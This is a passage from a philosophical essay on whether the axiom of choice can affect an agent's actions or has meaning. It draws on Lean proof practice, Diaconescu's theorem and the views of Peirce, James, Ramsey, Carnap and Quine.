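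Easwaran and the mathematician Henry Towsner later made a broader argument about hyperreals in science, which Easwaran summarises in *Realism in Mathematics* (2020). The real numbers are rigid, meaning that any relabelling that moves a number disturbs addition, multiplication or order. So once we choose a unit, such as the kilogram, each mass corresponds to one particular real number. Systems of hyperreals can lack this property, in which case different infinitesimals could play exactly the same role, and nothing in the world would correspond to the difference between them. Easwaran thinks this lack of rigidity is connected to the hyperreals' dependence on the axiom of choice. He considers the hyperreals good mathematics and accepts that their consequences for ordinary real numbers have empirical meaning, but he objects to treating the hyperreals themselves as part of a literal description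 of the world.

The 2019 reply maintains that hyperreals have as good a claim to be applicable as the real numbers. It notes that some systems of hyperreals are rigid, so the argument from relabelling does not cover all of them. It also cites Edward Nelson, who introduced infinitesimals without adding any new numbers. His axioms add the word "standard" to the language of set theory, and an infinitesimal is then a nonzero real number closer to zero than every nonzero standard one. The ordinary theory of length and probability also depends on some form of the axiom of choice. ZF alone cannot rule out that the real numbers are a countable union of countable sets, in which case the usual rule for adding up lengths would fail.

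This last point shows that depending on choice does not by itself disqualify a piece of mathematics from science. But the ordinary theory of length requires only dependent choice, which is too weak to prove that a free ultrafilter exists. Rigidity does not fully answer Easwaran's worry about credences. A rigid system distinguishes each of its infinitesimals from the others, but something about the agent must still determine which system, and which number in it, describes the agent's beliefs.

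An artificial agent's program could partly determine which ultrafilter the agent uses. If the code includes the rule "when the chances are otherwise equal, treat odd as more likely", that rule is a physical fact about the agent and corresponds to choosing an ultrafilter that contains the odd numbers. A finite program can settle any number of such cases by rule. It cannot settle every set of tickets separately, because there are uncountably many sets, but the agent can only bet on the sets it can describe.

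## Indirect ways in which the axiom can affect an agent

An axiom can change what an agent does even if the agent doesn't care whether the axiom is true. An AI that writes proofs has to follow the rules of its proof checker, and an AI that works with mathematicians has to anticipate their opinions. An agent might also adopt the axiom to save work or to gain new ways of describing the world.

### Choice in Lean

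Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's textbook, describes a choice principle, which takes a proof that something exists and returns a particular example. A definition that uses the principle to produce an object cannot run as a program, and its writer must mark it "noncomputable".

Suppose an AI has to define a function that gives the numerator and denominator of any rational number. It cannot read them off a fraction, because 2/4 and 3/6 are the same number. *What is the computational substance of the axiom of choice?*, a blog post by tailcalled, compares two solutions. The first uses the axiom of choice to pick one of the fractions equal to each rational number. This proves that a suitable function exists, but nobody can tell whether it picks 1/2 or a billion over two billion. The second uses the fraction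 in lowest terms. It needs an extra proof that the lowest terms are unique, but a computer can calculate the result. An AI would write the second version if it were told to avoid choice or if it needed to run the function.

Lean's choice principle also supports reasoning that doesn't seem to involve choosing anything. Together with Lean's other axioms, it implies the law of excluded middle, which states that every statement is either true or false. This is Diaconescu's theorem. For any statement *P*, the proof goes as follows:

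1. Let *L* contain 0, and also 1 if *P* is true. Let *R* contain 1, and also 0 if *P* is true.
2. Neither set is empty, so a choice function picks a member of each.
3. If the two picks are equal, *L* and *R* have a member in common, so *P* is true.
4. If *P* is true, *L* and *R* are the same set, so the function must pick the same member for both. If the picks differ, *P* is therefore false.
5. Each pick is 0 or 1, so one can always tell whether they are equal. Hence *P* is either true or false.

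As a result, much ordinary reasoning in Lean depends on choice. According to an August 2026 analysis by a software tool listed on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, 66.62% of the 437,429 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, depend on choice. Only 1.22% of the 47,621 theorems in set.mm do. That is the main library of Metamath, an older system for computer-checked mathematics. Much of the gap probably comes from excluded middle, which set.mm includes in its basic logic.

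Telling an AI to avoid Lean's choice axiom therefore restricts it much more than telling it to avoid the axiom of choice in set theory. A flip test in Lean should add excluded middle as a separate axiom before removing choice, or it will mostly measure the effect of changing the logic.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct, in a declaration quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

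The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* allows a finished proof to use at most three axioms. One makes statements that imply each other equal, another lets equivalent objects be treated as a single object, and the third is choice. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked Alpöge's files and found that the five main theorems depend only on these axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). An AI that had to avoid choice could not use even Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib's definition of the zeta function depends on choice.

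Yet choice cannot be essential to the theorem, because the hypothesis has an arithmetical form. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias found a simple one, an equivalent claim about adding up divisors. For a whole number *n*, let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The claim is that for every *n* above 1, the divisors of *n* add up to less than

H + e^H × ln H

For *n* = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the formula gives about 28.32. A program could test the numbers in turn and halt if it found an exception. The hypothesis implies that this program never halts.

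One could remove choice from the proof in three steps:

1. Translate the Lean proof into set theory. Work by Mario Carneiro in 2019 implies that ZFC is strong enough for this if one adds finitely many inaccessible cardinals, the fairly small large cardinals mentioned earlier. Set theory has excluded middle in its logic, so that law no longer depends on choice.
2. Replace the conclusion with Lagarias's arithmetical claim.
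3. Relativise the proof to Gödel's universe L, where ZF proves the axiom of choice. Inaccessible cardinals remain inaccessible in L, so ZF with the same number of them proves the claim.

This method removes the axiom of choice but not the inaccessible cardinals. Proofs in Lean seldom need the extra strength these cardinals provide, but it would take a separate argument to show that this proof does not.

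### What the checker accepts

The Lean example is a possible objection to Yudkowsky's claim, because an AI that is allowed to use choice writes different text from one that isn't. A defender can reply that the text depends on what the AI believes about its instructions and its checker, not on whether it thinks the axiom is true. An AI that thought the axiom was false would still use it if it wanted a proof that Lean would accept, and one that thought it was true would still leave it out if its user had asked for a proof without choice.

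This reply is convincing. A checker is a program, so whether it accepts a particular file is an arithmetical question, and believing the axiom of choice does not help prove the answer. The answer can also depend on details unrelated to mathematical truth. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that when Sutherland ran the Riemann proof through a checker called lean4lean, five of its 175,187 files reached a limit on the number of calculation steps. They passed after he raised the limit.

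Beliefs about proof-checking software matter more as proofs get longer. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Alpöge's proof is too long for any human to check, so people's confidence in it depends on the software. An agent that wants to act on the theorem has to decide whether to trust that software. The agent's opinion of the axiom of choice is irrelevant here too, because ZF with the same inaccessible cardinals proves the same thing about the program that searches for exceptions.

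An AI that designs a new checker has no existing rules to predict and must decide which axioms to include. It could still decide without asking whether the axiom of choice is true. It would want the checker to work with existing libraries and to prove nothing false about programs. Adding choice to ZF cannot introduce false conclusions about programs. The AI's belief in the axiom would affect the design only if the AI wanted the checker to prove truths about all sets for their own sake. It would then have a goal about infinite structures, as did the agent that carved statements on a wall.

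### What people believe

An agent may also need to predict people's attitudes to the axiom. Suppose it is preparing a paper and could spend a day removing choice from the proofs. If an objection from the referee would be ten times as bad as losing the day, the work is worthwhile if the referee is more than 10% likely to object to choice. The agent can estimate this probability from the referee's own papers. Such beliefs are about people rather than sets, and Yudkowsky allowed for them in 2004.

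The axiom's truth would become relevant again if it were evidence about what people think, as the truth of a statement often is. For example, if a program halts after an hour, someone who runs it will probably come to believe that it halts. But it is hard to see how the truth of the axiom of choice could cause anyone to believe it. Mathematicians base their opinions on what they can prove with the axiom and on how plausible it seems to them, and an agent can study both directly.

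Gödel, however, held that people have something like a perception of sets. *Mathematics without representation?* (Pérez Carballo, 2015) includes this view among the standard explanations of how anyone could know facts about mathematical objects. If Gödel was right, the truth of the axiom might help explain why most mathematicians accept it. An agent that believed the axiom would then have an extra reason to expect future mathematicians to accept it too, and it might act on that expectation. Yudkowsky's claim therefore requires that people have no such perception, or at least that it doesn't affect their beliefs. This assumption seems reasonable, since the axiom's usefulness is enough to explain its popularity.

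People may also ask the agent whether the axiom is true. It can answer that most mathematicians accept the axiom, that ZF neither proves nor refutes it, and that programs behave the same either way. Some people will still want to know whether it is really true. Pérez Carballo quotes the logician Solomon Feferman, who wrote that the objectivity of mathematics lies in its "stability and coherence" as many people communicate, criticise and extend it. If Feferman is right, an accurate account of how mathematicians have treated the axiom would cover whatever objective standing it has. Someone who agreed with Gödel would say that this account leaves out whether the axiom is true.

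### The convenience of a general theorem

Choice often lets mathematicians prove one theorem for all cases instead of adding conditions or treating some cases separately. For example, ZFC proves that every vector space has a basis. A vector space is a collection of objects that one can add together and multiply by numbers, such as arrows in three-dimensional space. A basis is a set of these objects from which one can make every other in exactly one way, as one can make any arrow from arrows pointing east, north and up.

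ZF proves that a vector space has a basis if its members can be put in a numbered list. The basis consists of every member that is not a linear combination of earlier ones. An agent that doesn't assume the axiom of choice can store this result as a single theorem, but each time it uses the theorem it has to check that such a list exists. The check is easy for anything a computer can represent, because the computer stores each object as a finite string, and finite strings have a natural order. In such cases, the axiom saves the agent one short step.

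This reason to adopt choice is much weaker than Yudkowsky's compression argument for adopting ZFC. The theorem with the condition covers every vector space that a computer can represent, so the theorem without it explains nothing more about physical processes.

In practice, though, the axiom saves a lot of work, because mathematicians have already built their libraries around it. An AI that refused to use any theorem that depends on Lean's choice axiom would be unable to use two-thirds of Mathlib. It might need far longer to verify software, and so could miss a deadline. This is probably the largest practical effect of choice on an AI today. But the effect comes from refusing to use the axiom, and an agent that doubts the axiom has no reason to refuse when it only wants arithmetical conclusions.

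### Feferman's weaker system

Feferman argued in the early 1990s that science needs far less than set theory. He described a system called W, after the mathematician Hermann Weyl, in which one can develop the usual theory of real numbers, functions and integrals. W proves the same statements about natural numbers as Peano arithmetic (PA). Feferman proposed that W is enough for all, or almost all, of the mathematics that scientists apply.

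Feferman supported this by developing the mathematics in W, one area after another. The standard mathematics of quantum mechanics, for example, uses infinite-dimensional spaces in which some countable list of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, so explicit constructions that work through the list can replace general arguments that use choice. Feferman discussed Pitowsky's model of spin as a possible exception, but Kellner's counting argument gives good reason to think that physics does not need the model.

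If Feferman's proposal is correct, the success of science is not evidence for the axiom of choice or even for uncountable sets, which weakens Quine's argument from the needs of science. However, scientists may still find W inconvenient, because they learn from textbooks that assume ZFC, and a proof in W may require extra work to find the right countable list.

Science also needs less mathematics than an agent that reasons about programs does. An agent limited to W could do physics, but it could prove no more about programs than an agent using PA, so it would miss some of the safe bets that ZF makes available without the axiom of choice.

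### New distinctions

Pérez Carballo (2011), in *Rationality without representation*, argues that accepting a mathematical theory means adopting new distinctions among the ways the world could be. Learning an ordinary fact rules out some of these possibilities, while accepting a mathematical theory only divides them more finely. On this view, mathematics affects people in a way that has little to do with believing mathematical facts.

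He compares this to adding a small street to a map. The addition lets travellers ask whether they are north or south of that street, though it does not show them where they are. Similarly, someone who has never heard of quarks cannot wonder whether quarks are tiny. A mathematical example is the statement that the number of houses on Elm Street is odd. Without the concept of an odd number, one would need an infinitely long sentence to say this, beginning "There is one house on Elm Street, or there are three, or five".

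His main example is Leonhard Euler's work on Königsberg, a city where seven bridges connected four areas of land. Euler asked whether anyone could cross each bridge exactly once and finish at the starting point. He treated each area as a point and each bridge as a line between two points. In a connected network, a round trip that uses every line exactly once exists exactly when every point has an even number of lines. In Königsberg every point had an odd number, so no such trip was possible.

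Euler may have known how many bridges reached each area before he could answer the question. Pérez Carballo describes such a mind as split into fragments, each with its own way of dividing up the possibilities. The theory of networks provided a new division that was easy to relate to both fragments, so Euler could use what he knew in one to answer a question in the other. This could easily change what someone does, since a guide who understood the theory would stop looking for a route.

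New distinctions can also improve explanations. Pérez Carballo borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A cubical peg slightly less than an inch high fits through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole an inch wide. One could in principle derive this from the positions and movements of all the particles, but an explanation based on the shapes is better because it leaves out irrelevant details and also works for other pegs. An agent can therefore have good reasons to accept a theory even if mathematics describes no special realm of facts.

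### Whether choice adds any distinctions

Pérez Carballo leaves open whether his account extends to very abstract theories, such as those about large cardinals. But an appendix to the thesis covers accepting a statement that one's current theory does not settle, and one can apply its method to the axiom of choice.

The appendix represents an agent's mathematical views by a set of structures, which one can think of as the models of the theory it accepts. Each structure provides a way to describe physical systems, according to whether they share that structure. The agent uses the descriptions that all its structures provide. Accepting an independent statement removes some structures, and those that remain may have more descriptions in common.

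For an agent that starts with ZF, accepting the axiom of choice rules out the models in which choice fails. This does not help the agent describe any finite physical system. A finite system cannot have the structure of a whole model of ZF, because these models are infinite. Pérez Carballo also allows a system to match only part of a structure, but every finite network of bridges has a counterpart in every model of ZF, including those in which choice fails.

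The axiom of choice could distinguish between universes with infinitely many objects. Some relation between the objects might have the structure of a countable model of ZF, and choice would be true in some of these models and false in others. To describe the difference, the agent would have to understand the axiom as a condition that a structure may or may not satisfy, but it would not have to decide whether choice is true of all sets. No finite number of observations could show the agent which kind of universe it was in.

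Pérez Carballo suggests that abstract theories might instead draw distinctions among less abstract theories. Accepting choice often removes distinctions at that level. For example, we can define a set as infinite if the number of its members is not a natural number, or if we can pair off all its members with only some of them, as we can pair off the natural numbers with the even ones. ZFC proves that the two definitions are equivalent, but ZF cannot. An agent that accepts choice therefore needs only one concept of infinity, while an agent limited to ZF may need two.

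Ignoring a difference can be useful, and Pérez Carballo notes that Euler's theory helped partly by leaving out details of the city. But ZF already proves that the two definitions agree for any set of finite strings, so an agent that stores its data as strings gains nothing from ignoring the difference between them unless it also studies sets that it cannot store.

By 2015 Pérez Carballo was inclined to say that a mathematical concept gets its role from its inferential connections to other mathematical concepts and its links to empirical ones. On this view, the axiom of choice adds many connections among an agent's mathematical concepts, such as the inference that every vector space has a basis. But it gives the agent no new conclusions about what any program will do.

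## Does having no effect on action make a statement meaningless?

Even if every agent with ordinary goals would act the same with or without the axiom of choice, the axiom might still have meaning for them. Yudkowsky concludes that it has none. He relies on the effect criterion, under which a statement has meaning for an agent only if it can affect what the agent does, but he does not argue for this criterion. Philosophers have defended similar principles since the 1870s, though most of them treated mathematics as a special case or came to worry about it.

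### Peirce on beliefs as habits

The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce held in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that thought exists to produce beliefs and that a belief is a habit of action. On his view, two beliefs that would lead to the same actions in all possible circumstances are the same belief, even if someone asserts one and denies the other. To find out what a concept means, he recommended considering which effects of its object could conceivably have practical bearings. He held that our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the object.

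One of Peirce's examples is the Catholic doctrine that consecrated wine is literally blood. Protestants deny this, but both sides expect the wine to look, taste and behave like wine forever, so Peirce thought it foolish of them to think they disagreed.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* uses gravity to explain Peirce's three grades of clarity. Anyone who can walk has a working grasp of gravity, and someone who can define it as an attracting force understands it better. Applying the maxim about effects gives the third and highest grade. Mathematicians have the first two grades for the axiom of choice, since they use it fluently and can state it exactly. To reach the third, on Peirce's view, they would also have to say what practical effects it could have.

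Peirce's test is easier to pass than Yudkowsky's because Peirce counts what a belief would lead someone to do in any possible circumstances, "no matter how improbable they may be". Yudkowsky asks whether the belief changes the probabilities of an agent's actions. If infinitely many hat players could somehow assemble their representatives, believing the axiom would give them a reason to try, so the axiom would pass Peirce's test. But it can't pass this way if such players are impossible.

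Xu (2014), in *How To Make Pure Mathematical Ideas Clear*, quotes a 1901 dictionary entry in which Peirce admitted that someone could misapply his maxim to reject irrational numbers such as √2, the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side. No measurement can show that this ratio is irrational, because there are fractions as close to √2 as one likes. Peirce's defence in 1903 used a polygon with infinitely many sides. Xu points out that this relies on infinitesimals and continuity, which are even harder to justify by their effects.

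The irrationality of √2 is less of a problem for the effect criterion. It means that no positive whole numbers *p* and *q* satisfy *p*² = 2*q*². A program that searches for such a pair will therefore never halt, and an agent can bet that it won't.

Larger infinities are harder for pragmatism to account for. Peirce wrote to the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller in 1906 that "if anything violates the principle of pragmatism it is these". But he did not doubt that the concepts were valid, because they guide the conduct of the logicians who work with them. By that standard the axiom of choice has meaning, since mathematicians who accept it write different proofs from those who don't.

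But in 1903 Peirce had rejected a similar defence. He said that counting people's conduct about words as practical would let in all the nonsense that pragmatism was meant to exclude. A theologian's belief about wine, for example, also affects what he or she writes. Mathematics differs, according to the 1906 letter, because its concepts are exact enough to impose definite logical obligations. Anyone who accepts the axiom of choice, for instance, must accept that every set can be well-ordered. This is a sensible distinction, but it bases meaning on rules of inference rather than practical effects.

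### James on idle disputes

William James made Peirce's maxim famous. In *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture published in 1907, he describes campers arguing about whether a man walking around a tree goes round a squirrel that always keeps the trunk between them. He does if "go round" means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel always faces him. Once the campers make this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

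James concluded that two views with no practical difference between them "mean practically the same thing", which is a weaker claim than calling them meaningless. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, whom James quotes, came closer to Yudkowsky's position. He taught that an alternative has no sense if nothing in the world would be different were it true. He compared one long dispute in chemistry to people arguing over whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise.

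James's version, applied directly to the axiom of choice, would imply that the axiom and its negation mean practically the same thing. That is a problem because a mathematician who treated them as interchangeable within one theory could prove anything. James's test is more plausible when applied to whole theories. ZF with the axiom and ZF with its negation are equally good for predicting what programs will do, so choosing between them for that purpose would be pointless.

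James did not expect mathematics to pass a test of experience. His *Pragmatism* (1907), which contains the lecture, describes "1 and 1 make 2" as a relation between ideas that is unconditionally true and obvious at a glance. The hundredth decimal of π is already determined, even if nobody has computed it, because the usual rules would produce it. The axiom of choice fits neither description, since mathematicians argued about it for decades and it cannot be derived from the other axioms. James says that when two scientific theories fit all the known truths equally well, we choose between them by elegance or economy. That could be a reason to adopt the axiom without calling the question meaningless.

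### Ramsey on useful actions and rules

In *Facts and Propositions*, Frank Ramsey (1927) describes a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. One could say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, meaning that its behaviour is useful if and only if they are. More generally, to believe *p* in this sense is to act in ways that are useful exactly when *p* is true.

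The robot that wants to carve true statements about sets can believe the axiom of choice in this sense, because carving the axiom achieves the robot's goal exactly when the axiom is true. An agent that cares only about the physical world seems to have no action whose success depends on whether the axiom is true.

But Ramsey proposed this account only for beliefs like the chicken's. For beliefs that people express in words, he was certain only that meaning depends on the actions an assertion would lead to, or more vaguely on its causes and effects. He also thought that pure mathematics consists of tautologies, which rule out no possibilities and so express no belief. In a 1925 essay he called the axiom of choice, under its older name of the multiplicative axiom, "the most evident tautology". If he was right, the axiom has no effect because it is bound to be true. Yudkowsky would then be correct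 about the agent's actions but wrong to conclude that the axiom has no truth value.

Ramsey at first thought of an unlimited generalization as an infinitely long list of cases joined by "and". *Ramsey's Ubiquitous Pragmatism* explains that he gave this up and concluded that such a generalization is not a proposition. By 1929, in *General Propositions and Causality*, he was treating a law that all Fs are Gs as a rule for judging: "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G".

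On this view, Goodstein's theorem is a rule an agent could use to expect each Goodstein sequence it meets to stop. The axiom of choice becomes something like "if I meet a collection of nonempty sets, I shall regard it as having a choice function". An agent that handles only sets of finite strings does not need this rule, because it can always pick the first string in each set.

*Ryle on Hypotheticals* (2022) points out that people with opposing rules of this kind can still genuinely disagree, since one may turn out to be right about a particular F. It is hard to see how this could happen with the axiom of choice, since ZF, if consistent, cannot prove either side wrong. Ramsey's later view therefore separates Goodstein's theorem from the axiom much as Yudkowsky does. But people can understand a rule they never have occasion to use, so the axiom could be useless to an agent and still make sense.

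### The positivists' exemption and Carnap's frameworks

The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s tested factual claims by asking how anyone could verify them. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer held that a statement has literal meaning only if some possible observation is relevant to it or if it is analytic, meaning that its truth or falsity depends only on definitions. He used this test to dismiss much of metaphysics. Mathematical truths have no consequences for observation, but they passed Ayer's test because he considered them analytic, an exemption that Yudkowsky's criterion removes.

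The axiom of choice is an awkward case for the positivists, because it can be neither proved nor disproved from the other axioms of set theory, and it is unclear which definition would settle it. Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, thought people could adopt any logical rules they liked if they stated them clearly. In *The Logical Syntax of Language*, he showed that the axiom is analytic in one of his formal languages. His proof used the same axiom in the language he was reasoning in, so it could not persuade anyone who doubted the axiom.

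In 1950 Carnap distinguished questions inside a framework from questions about whether to adopt the framework. "Is there a prime number above 100?" is a question inside the framework of numbers, and we can answer it using the rules of arithmetic. Carnap thought that whether numbers *really* exist, apart from any such rules, is not a factual question. He thought the only sensible question to ask instead was whether to use the framework, which depends on how simple and useful it is.

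Inside ZFC, the question of whether the axiom of choice is true has a trivial answer, because the axiom is one of the rules. Inside ZF, one can state the question, but the rules don't settle it. Outside both frameworks, one can ask only whether to add the axiom. Carnap would therefore agree with Yudkowsky that there is no further fact about whether the axiom is really true. But he would reject the claim that an agent using ZF can't pose the question, because he thought the framework's rules give the sentence its meaning.

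### Quine's two positions

W. V. Quine rejected the distinction between analytic statements and the rest, so he could not exempt mathematics as Ayer had. Instead he justified mathematics by science's need for it, and he accepted uncountable sets only because the simplest known scientific theories seemed to require them. Feferman's work on the mathematics of science casts doubt on that claim. In 1986 Quine dismissed much larger sets as "mathematical recreation". Ash and Clarke-Doane quote this remark in *Intuition and Observation* and point out that ZFC implies that some of these sets exist, so Quine was rejecting at least one of its axioms.

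Yet Quine wrote in *Pursuit of Truth* (1990) that sentences about such sets have meaning because they use the same grammar and vocabulary as the mathematics that science applies. One could rewrite the grammar to exclude them, but he considered this unnatural gerrymandering.

Quine suggested a way to settle the axiom of choice. He thought simplicity and economy favoured the axiom that every set belongs to Gödel's constructible universe L. That axiom rules out many of the larger infinities and implies the axiom of choice. So Quine shared Yudkowsky's suspicion of higher set theory, but still thought choice was meaningful and that there was some reason to accept it.

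### Useful words in an idle sentence

Quine's remark about grammar leads to an objection. An agent that reasons in ZF can state the axiom of choice using only "member of" and logical words such as "every" and "there is". The same words occur in the theorems it uses to predict programs. If the meaning of a sentence comes from its words and how they fit together, the agent should understand the axiom. This is a particular problem for Yudkowsky because the 2004 message also recommends ZFC as a compressed explanation, and an agent that follows this advice can ask the question that he thinks nobody could translate into its language.

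A defender can reply that useful words do not always combine into a meaningful sentence. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "It is five o'clock on the sun". We know what five o'clock means on Earth, but the time of day there depends on the position of the sun, so we have no idea what would make the sentence true. Perhaps "choice function" likewise makes sense only for collections that someone can describe. The comparison is weak, though, because we have no rules for telling the time on the sun, while ZF has precise rules for reasoning about all collections, from which we can derive many consequences of the axiom.

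The defender could instead design an agent without the vocabulary of set theory. By a theorem that William Craig published in 1953, one can build a theory whose theorems are exactly the arithmetical theorems of ZF and whose language does not mention sets. A search through ZF proofs finds these theorems in some order, and the new theory's *n*th axiom is *n* copies of the *n*th theorem joined by "and". A computer can then check whether a sentence is an axiom by counting the copies and running the search until it has found that many theorems.

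An agent with these axioms could prove everything about programs that ZF proves, but it could not state the axiom of choice. However, the program that recognises its axioms still has to search through ZF proofs, and the agent has lost the short general principles that made set theory a good explanation. So it is difficult for Yudkowsky to have an agent that benefits from the compression of set theory and also cannot ask about the axiom of choice.

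### Beliefs that work only together

A belief seldom affects action by itself. Ramsey noted that no single action always follows from a belief, and that a belief may lead to no action except in particular circumstances. Quine argued that experience tests our beliefs in groups. If so, testing the axiom of choice on its own may give a misleading result.

One can make this precise. Take a program that never halts, although ZF cannot prove this, and consider two statements:

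- A: the axiom of choice is true.
- B: either the axiom of choice is false or the program never halts.

Adding the axiom of choice (A) to ZF yields no new theorems about programs. Neither does adding B, because B follows from the negation of A, and adding that negation yields none either. But A and B together imply that the program never halts, so an agent that already accepted B would have a new reason to sell a ticket on the program if it came to accept A.

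The best reply is to ask why the agent would believe B. If it believes B because the program seems unlikely to halt, it can act on that without the axiom. If it believes B because it rejects the axiom of choice, it should reconsider B when it changes its mind about that axiom. So an agent with good reasons for its beliefs has little use for B.

The objection has more force when the background theory is different. Peter Aczel's constructive set theory omits the law of excluded middle and proves far less about programs than ZF does. Adding the axiom of choice to it restores part of that law, by Diaconescu's argument, and yields many new theorems about programs. So the axiom's lack of effect depends on ZF as well as on the axiom itself.

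Yudkowsky could respond by applying the criterion to whole theories. ZF with the axiom, ZF with its negation and ZF with neither would then be equivalent for an agent that predicts programs. But this would not support the original claim that a particular sentence lies outside the agent's concepts.

### Meaning that varies between agents

By the effect criterion, the axiom of choice has meaning for the robot that carves true statements, but not for a robot that makes paperclips. The axiom would gain meaning for the paperclip robot if a programmer gave it the goal of carving true statements. This seems backwards, since a robot has to understand what a statement means before it can try to carve only true ones. It is also unclear how the two robots could discuss the axiom, or how the carving robot could tell the other what it was carving.

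Peirce and James avoid this problem by counting a statement as meaningful if it makes a difference to any possible agent. James's condition was that a real difference must matter to "somebody, somehow, somewhere and somewhen". A statement's meaning then doesn't depend on who hears it, but a single robot that cares about sets is enough to give the axiom meaning for everyone.

To avoid that result, a defender has to exclude goals about sets. One reason to do so is that a robot that wants to carve whichever sentence matches a certain bit in its memory would behave exactly like the robot that wants to carve the truth, so their behaviour doesn't show that either one cares about sets. But the same reasoning would also exclude goals that make sense. For example, a robot might want a distant planet to have forests long after the robot has shut down, and its behaviour would also match that of a robot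 following a stored bit.

### Applying the criterion to itself

Critics objected that the positivists' principle of verification was neither verifiable nor true by definition, and so was meaningless by its own standard. The effect criterion seems at first to meet its own standard, because accepting it can change what people do. A designer who accepts it might leave the axiom of choice out of an agent's memory, and a mathematician might move to another field. When Yudkowsky wrote that he acknowledged only those mathematical questions that can affect an action, he was partly announcing what he would pay attention to.

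However, a policy can produce all these effects without a theory of meaning. Suppose two designers both refuse to spend memory or computing time on statements that cannot affect an agent's actions. One thinks such statements are meaningless, and the other thinks they are meaningful but useless. They will build the same machine. If we again set aside differences in what they say, the first designer's belief about meaning has no effect beyond the policy's. By the effect criterion, their disagreement is meaningless.

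Following Carnap, Yudkowsky could present the criterion as a proposal about how to design agents or use the word "meaning". A proposal is neither true nor false, so it does not have to pass a test for statements and can be judged by its results. But then a set theorist who still asks whether the axiom is true has only declined the proposal and has not made a mistake.

### Meaning and importance

Having no effect on action seems to make a question unimportant rather than meaningless. For example, nobody will ever act on whether the number of grains of sand on a particular beach was odd at noon on some day in 1500, but the question makes sense.

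Peirce sometimes treated meaning and importance as the same thing. In the 1906 letter he wrote that pragmatism "gives some symbols much more meaning than others", and that the hundredth decimal of π has very little meaning. It would be more natural to say that the digit matters very little. James distinguished meaning from importance by comparing unneeded truths to goods in cold storage, which may become useful in an emergency.

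A defender can answer that the criterion concerns what *could* affect an agent, since somebody might have counted the grains and bet on the result. Peirce considered a similar case, a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything can scratch it. In 1878 he thought that calling it soft would be inconvenient but not false. By 1906 he argued instead that its hardness was real because it was connected with the diamond's other properties and with other diamonds. The axiom of choice has no comparable connections to anything a program does, so it differs from both the diamond's hardness and the number of grains.

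This reply shows that the criterion is more than a measure of importance. But it establishes only that an agent cannot gather evidence about the axiom, and one can understand a question without being able to find the answer. The proof that choice makes no difference to programs also depends on a case where the axiom's meaning is clear. Inside L, the axiom means that every constructible collection of nonempty sets has a constructible choice function, and this is a theorem of ZF. If any part of the axiom's meaning is unclear, it is what "every set" covers when the sets need not be constructible.

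### The comparison with free will

Yudkowsky says that asking whether the axiom is true is like asking whether free will exists. The agent can ask whether humans believe in free will, but not whether they have it. Peirce made a similar point in 1878 about a man who is ashamed of giving in to a temptation and wonders whether he could have resisted. He would have acted differently if he had willed to, but it is also true that a strong enough temptation, once it has begun to work, will produce its effect however he struggles. Which fact he should emphasise depends on what he wants to know, such as whether he deserves blame. Peirce called this a question about "the arrangement of facts".

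Free will is not an obvious example of an idle question, though. Peirce thought that one side in the wider debate denied important facts. James listed "fated or free?" among the disputes his method should clarify. Later in the lectures, he argued that belief in free will has practical meaning because it lets us hope that the future can improve on the past.

In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky recommended asking why we think we have free will instead of whether we have it. We can likewise ask why the axiom of choice seems true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zermelo restated the axiom in 1908 without mentioning choices: for any collection of nonempty sets with no members in common, there is a set that shares exactly one member with each. We can picture starting with all the members and removing some from each set until one is left. Our experience with finite collections could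 explain why the axiom seems evident, whether or not it is true for infinite ones.

But explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the question behind it is confused. Experience with small numbers explains why people believe that *a* + *b* always equals *b* + *a*, and that statement is meaningful and true. The axiom of choice also has an exact formulation, while much of the debate about free will is over what "free" means.

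### Mathematics and physics

In the 2009 exchange on LessWrong, the defender of mainstream mathematics accused its critics of confusing the map with the territory. Mathematics supplies the maps, so even if there were finitely many particles, describing them might still take infinitely many numbers. The defender argued that anyone who rejects part of mathematics as unconnected to reality must be assuming a particular model of reality, which science may later replace, and that to be consistent they should reject all of pure mathematics.

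This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's remark that he had never observed a large cardinal. It is less effective against the 2004 argument, which concerns what a belief does inside an agent and does not require mathematical objects to have physical counterparts. Nobody could build a physical copy of the whole Goodstein sequence starting from 4, but Yudkowsky counted the theorem about such sequences as relevant.

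Even so, the effect criterion depends on physics in one respect, because physics determines which situations an agent could face. If agents could take in infinitely many observations before acting, the axiom of choice would still prove nothing new about programs, but agents might no longer be equivalent to programs.

### One universe of sets or many

Gödel believed that the axioms of set theory describe a reality independent of us, and that the axiom of choice is therefore either true or false. Ash and Clarke-Doane quote him on two kinds of evidence for axioms. He wrote that some axioms "force themselves upon us as being true", and that we can also judge axioms by their consequences, as physicists judge laws of nature.

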